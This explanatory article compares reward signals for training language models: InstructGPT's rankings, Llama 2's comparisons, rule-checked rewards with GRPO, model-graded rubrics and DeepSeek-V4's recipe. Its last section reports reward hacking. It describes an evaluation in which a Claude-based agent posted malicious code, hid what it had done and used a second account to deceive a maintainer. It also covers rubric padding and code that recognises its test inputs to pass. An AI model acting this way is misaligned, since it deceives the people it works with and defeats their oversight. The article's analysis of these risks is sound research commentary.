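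Labellers ranked four to nine answers at once because this was faster than judging separate pairs. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The pairs from one ranking are not independent. If a labeller carelessly puts the best of nine answers last, eight pairs are wrong.

This caused a practical problem. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because it met each answer up to eight times. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaging the penalty:

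loss = −(2 / (K(K−1))) × sum over pairs of ln σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. A prompt with nine answers then counts no more than a prompt with four, and the network processes each answer only once.

Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model trained only on the demonstrations about 73% of the time, so adding rankings helped. This doesn't show that rankings are a better signal than demonstrations, because InstructGPT was trained on both and used about 12 times as much training compute. Nobody tried spending the same labour on more demonstrations. Labellers also judged the models by comparing answers, which is what the reward model had learned to predict.

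Ouyang and colleagues say that comparisons may not be the most efficient signal, and suggest having people edit or criticise answers instead. They also noticed that InstructGPT often hedged when a question had an obvious answer. They suspect this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility. If so, labellers who followed the instructions more consistently would have made the problem worse.

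### Meta's case for comparisons

A year later, Meta relied much more heavily on comparisons. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that many on the team initially preferred written demonstrations because they give a denser signal. The team stopped after 27,540 demonstrations and went on to collect 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for each demonstration.

The developers give several reasons for preferring comparisons to demonstrations. People write very differently, and a model that copies them learns from their worst answers as well as their best. Copying also limits the model to what the best writers can do, whereas people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. Comparisons were cheaper and faster to collect, and people are "arguably" more consistent when comparing answers than when writing them.

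The evidence for these reasons is uneven. The researchers checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's answers were often as good as the contractors', which supports the point about the limits of copying. Their evidence for consistency is a chart in which the worst answers gradually disappear as training proceeds, but this could have other causes, and they don't measure whether people vary less when comparing answers. They chose pairs over other kinds of judgement mainly to collect a wider variety of prompts, not for consistency.

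In many of Meta's comparisons, labellers judged the two answers to be close in quality. They wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and said how much better their choice was. The reward model for helpfulness predicted 80.7% of choices correctly when the labeller had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 54.7% when the difference was negligible or the labeller was unsure. It averaged 63.2%. Labellers also agreed with each other more on the clear cases. Touvron and colleagues argue that the clear cases matter most for improving the model, and they changed the training penalty to require a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the stated preference was stronger.

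Touvron and colleagues collected the comparisons in weekly batches, using answers from the latest versions of the model. They warn that a reward model can quickly become inaccurate if it is trained only on answers from older versions. Early comparisons were insufficient in Atari for the same reason.

Meta also used comparisons to produce new demonstrations. The largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and Meta trained both the largest model and the smaller ones to copy it. For the first four versions, the reward model influenced training only in this way. Meta then added a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

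### Comparisons made by models and programs

Touvron and colleagues describe Constitutional AI, an alternative from Anthropic that replaces much of the human labour. A model criticises and revises its own answers, and the revisions replace human demonstrations. A model also ranks the answers in place of human raters. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers still depend heavily on human comparisons and that one major provider uses Constitutional AI, but adds that there is little transparency about the process.

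The developers of Mi:dm 2.0, a Korean and English model, first trained it on example answers and then on preferences from people or AI, according to *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026).

Some models can stand in for a human judge better than others. In Meta's tests, GPT-4 predicted 58.6% of the labellers' choices about helpfulness, while Meta's own reward model predicted 63.2%. However, GPT-4 had not been trained on those labellers' choices, and it is now an old model.

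Some comparisons don't need a judge. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training language models, Lambert gives the example of asking a model to describe the ocean, once with the instruction to use only lowercase letters and once without. A few lines of code can confirm which answer follows the instruction, and that answer is then treated as the preferred one in training. A correct solution to a mathematics problem can likewise be preferred to an incorrect one. In narrow areas like these, such pairs can work better than pairs chosen by general quality.

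### Answers checked by rule

A developer doesn't need pairwise preferences if a program can tell whether an answer is right. For mathematics, the program checks the final answer against a known solution, and for code it runs tests. *PaperGym* (2026) calls rewards from such checks the dominant way of training models to reason.

These checks are hand-written rewards, and they are usually sparse: an answer may run to thousands of tokens and receive a single 1 or 0 at the end. GRPO, an algorithm many developers use, turns these rewards into a training signal by comparing answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

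Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets the same score, including any mistakes in a solution that happened to end correctly. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

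GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group of answers, so a grader that is equally strict with every answer does no harm. Comparisons have the same advantage over ratings, so GRPO gets part of that advantage from absolute scores.

### Rubrics graded by a model

No simple program can check whether medical advice is good. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and have a language model decide whether an answer meets each one. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, use this formula:

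reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Faults have negative weights, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 1. The score is a weighted sum of features, like the delivery robot's reward, but a language model measures the features. They can therefore include criteria such as "advises the user to call an ambulance", and each prompt can have its own list.

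Choosing weights is a problem here too. Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for advising an ambulance, 3 for explaining the warning signs and 1 for being concise, and deducts 4 for stating a diagnosis as certain. An answer that concisely explains the signs but never mentions an ambulance scores 4/9, or 0.44. A wordy answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance for what is "certainly a heart attack" scores 1/9, or 0.11, even though most people would rather the user got that answer.

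*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write the rubric from the question and a reference answer. The model's instructions divide criteria into four categories (essential, important, optional and pitfall) and specify that leaving out something essential invalidates the answer. A plain weighted sum does not enforce this rule, as the chest pain example shows.

The choice of grader matters too, but a more accurate grader doesn't always produce a better model. Plesner and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with different models as graders. They measured each grader's accuracy by its agreement with three leading models. On one set of medical questions, training led to a score of 0.46 with Grok 4.20 as the grader and 0.45 with the much cheaper Gemma 4 26B. GPT oss 20B agreed with the leading models more often than Grok did, but training with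 it led to a score of only 0.37.

Training with a poor grader can make a model worse. One weak grader left the smallest student well below its score before training. Qwen3 8B also left models worse than before when used as a grader, even though its agreement score on the harder medical questions was about 0.76, the same as Gemma 4 26B's. Plesner and colleagues don't identify the cause, but one possibility they raise is that the agreement score counts every criterion equally, whereas training depends on which of several competing answers get higher totals.

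Grading is cheap if a developer can use a small model. Grading 1,000 medical answers costs an estimated $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, mostly because Gemma's price per token is lower. These estimates exclude the cost of writing the rubrics, and good medical rubrics may require doctors.

### DeepSeek's recipe

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek combines these signals. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, fine-tuning each on examples and then using reinforcement learning with GRPO. Rules and test cases supplied the reward where answers were easy to check. DeepSeek also added hand-written length penalties to the reward, varying them to produce versions that reason for a shorter or longer time.

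For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek stopped using the kind of reward model that InstructGPT and Llama 2 relied on. Instead, the model in training grades answers itself using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek states that this works better with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The last stage uses on-policy distillation to combine the skills of more than ten specialist models in one model.

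| | InstructGPT | Llama 2 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | Answers written by labellers | Public examples, then answers written by contractors | Fine-tuning of each specialist |
| Main source of reward | Human rankings | Human comparisons | Rules, tests and rubrics |
| What gives the score | One reward model | Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety | A program, or the model itself |
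| Last stage | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, with fresh comparisons | On-policy distillation from specialists |

All three developers trained their models first on demonstrations and then with rewards. This agrees with Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, in which comparisons worked poorly without a few demonstrations first. The biggest change is the source of the reward. Human comparisons supplied nearly all of it in 2022 and 2023, while in DeepSeek's recipe people mostly contribute through rules, rubrics and a small number of annotations. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites technical reports from several developers, including Xiaomi, as signs that rubrics, model judges and programmed checks now matter in large-scale training.

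Developers may have moved away from human comparisons because they cost more, because models became better at judging responses, or because mathematics and programming, which have checkable answers, became more important products. The change therefore doesn't prove that human comparisons are a worse signal.

DeepSeek's results can't settle the question either. DeepSeek changed the architecture, the initial training data and the final training stage since its previous version, so any of these could have produced a better test score. It also makes a claim about human annotations without reporting how many it used or directly comparing its method with the older kind of reward model. Having a model grade itself can also fail, as it did with Qwen3 8B, although DeepSeek's models are far larger and trained specifically for grading.

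A controlled experiment would change one signal and keep the rest the same. *Rubricon* (2026) does this on a small scale for rubrics. It trains the same 9-billion-parameter model with the same recipe on 1,204 medical prompts, using rubrics from two generators, and grades both models with rubrics written by experts. Repeating this for every signal in a commercial model would mean paying for a full training run each time.

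The cost of the labels is also hard to establish. At the price of $0.67 per comparison cited earlier, Meta's comparisons would have cost about $950,000. The real cost was probably higher, because Meta's labellers also wrote the prompts and the texts averaged about 800 tokens. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away. Contracts often prevent developers from releasing the data, and developers rarely publish their instructions to labellers. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a model behaves as those instructions describe, or how consistently the labellers followed them.

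### Learning to game the grading

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments on comparing clips, warned in a lecture in Toronto that models are learning to game their grading. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) summarises the argument that training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is not the same as helping people.

Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete its task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second account, which it used to pose as a user and argue that the request was reasonable. The agent deceived a person to reach a goal, but the example doesn't show which training signal, if any, taught it to do so.

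When training turns a signal into a score to maximise, a model may learn to raise the score without improving its answers. With human comparisons, it can learn to produce answers that look better to labellers than they are. Replacing the labellers with a model makes comparisons cheaper, but the judging model can have its own blind spots. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that rubrics can reward visible effort, such as rechecking a step, so a model learns to add more of it without improving the answer. A check of the final answer in mathematics is harder to fool, but in coding, a program can pass its tests by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs.

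Demonstrations are less exposed to reward hacking, because a model trained to copy them has no score to raise. This protection is weaker when the demonstrations come from another model that was trained on rewards. On-policy distillation can likewise pass on flaws that a specialist model learned during reinforcement learning.

New comparisons can correct such habits only if people notice them. At the same event as Christiano, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an adult. If labellers can't tell which answer is better, their agreement offers little protection.

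In an interview a week later, Christiano said he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control, according to the summary in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*.
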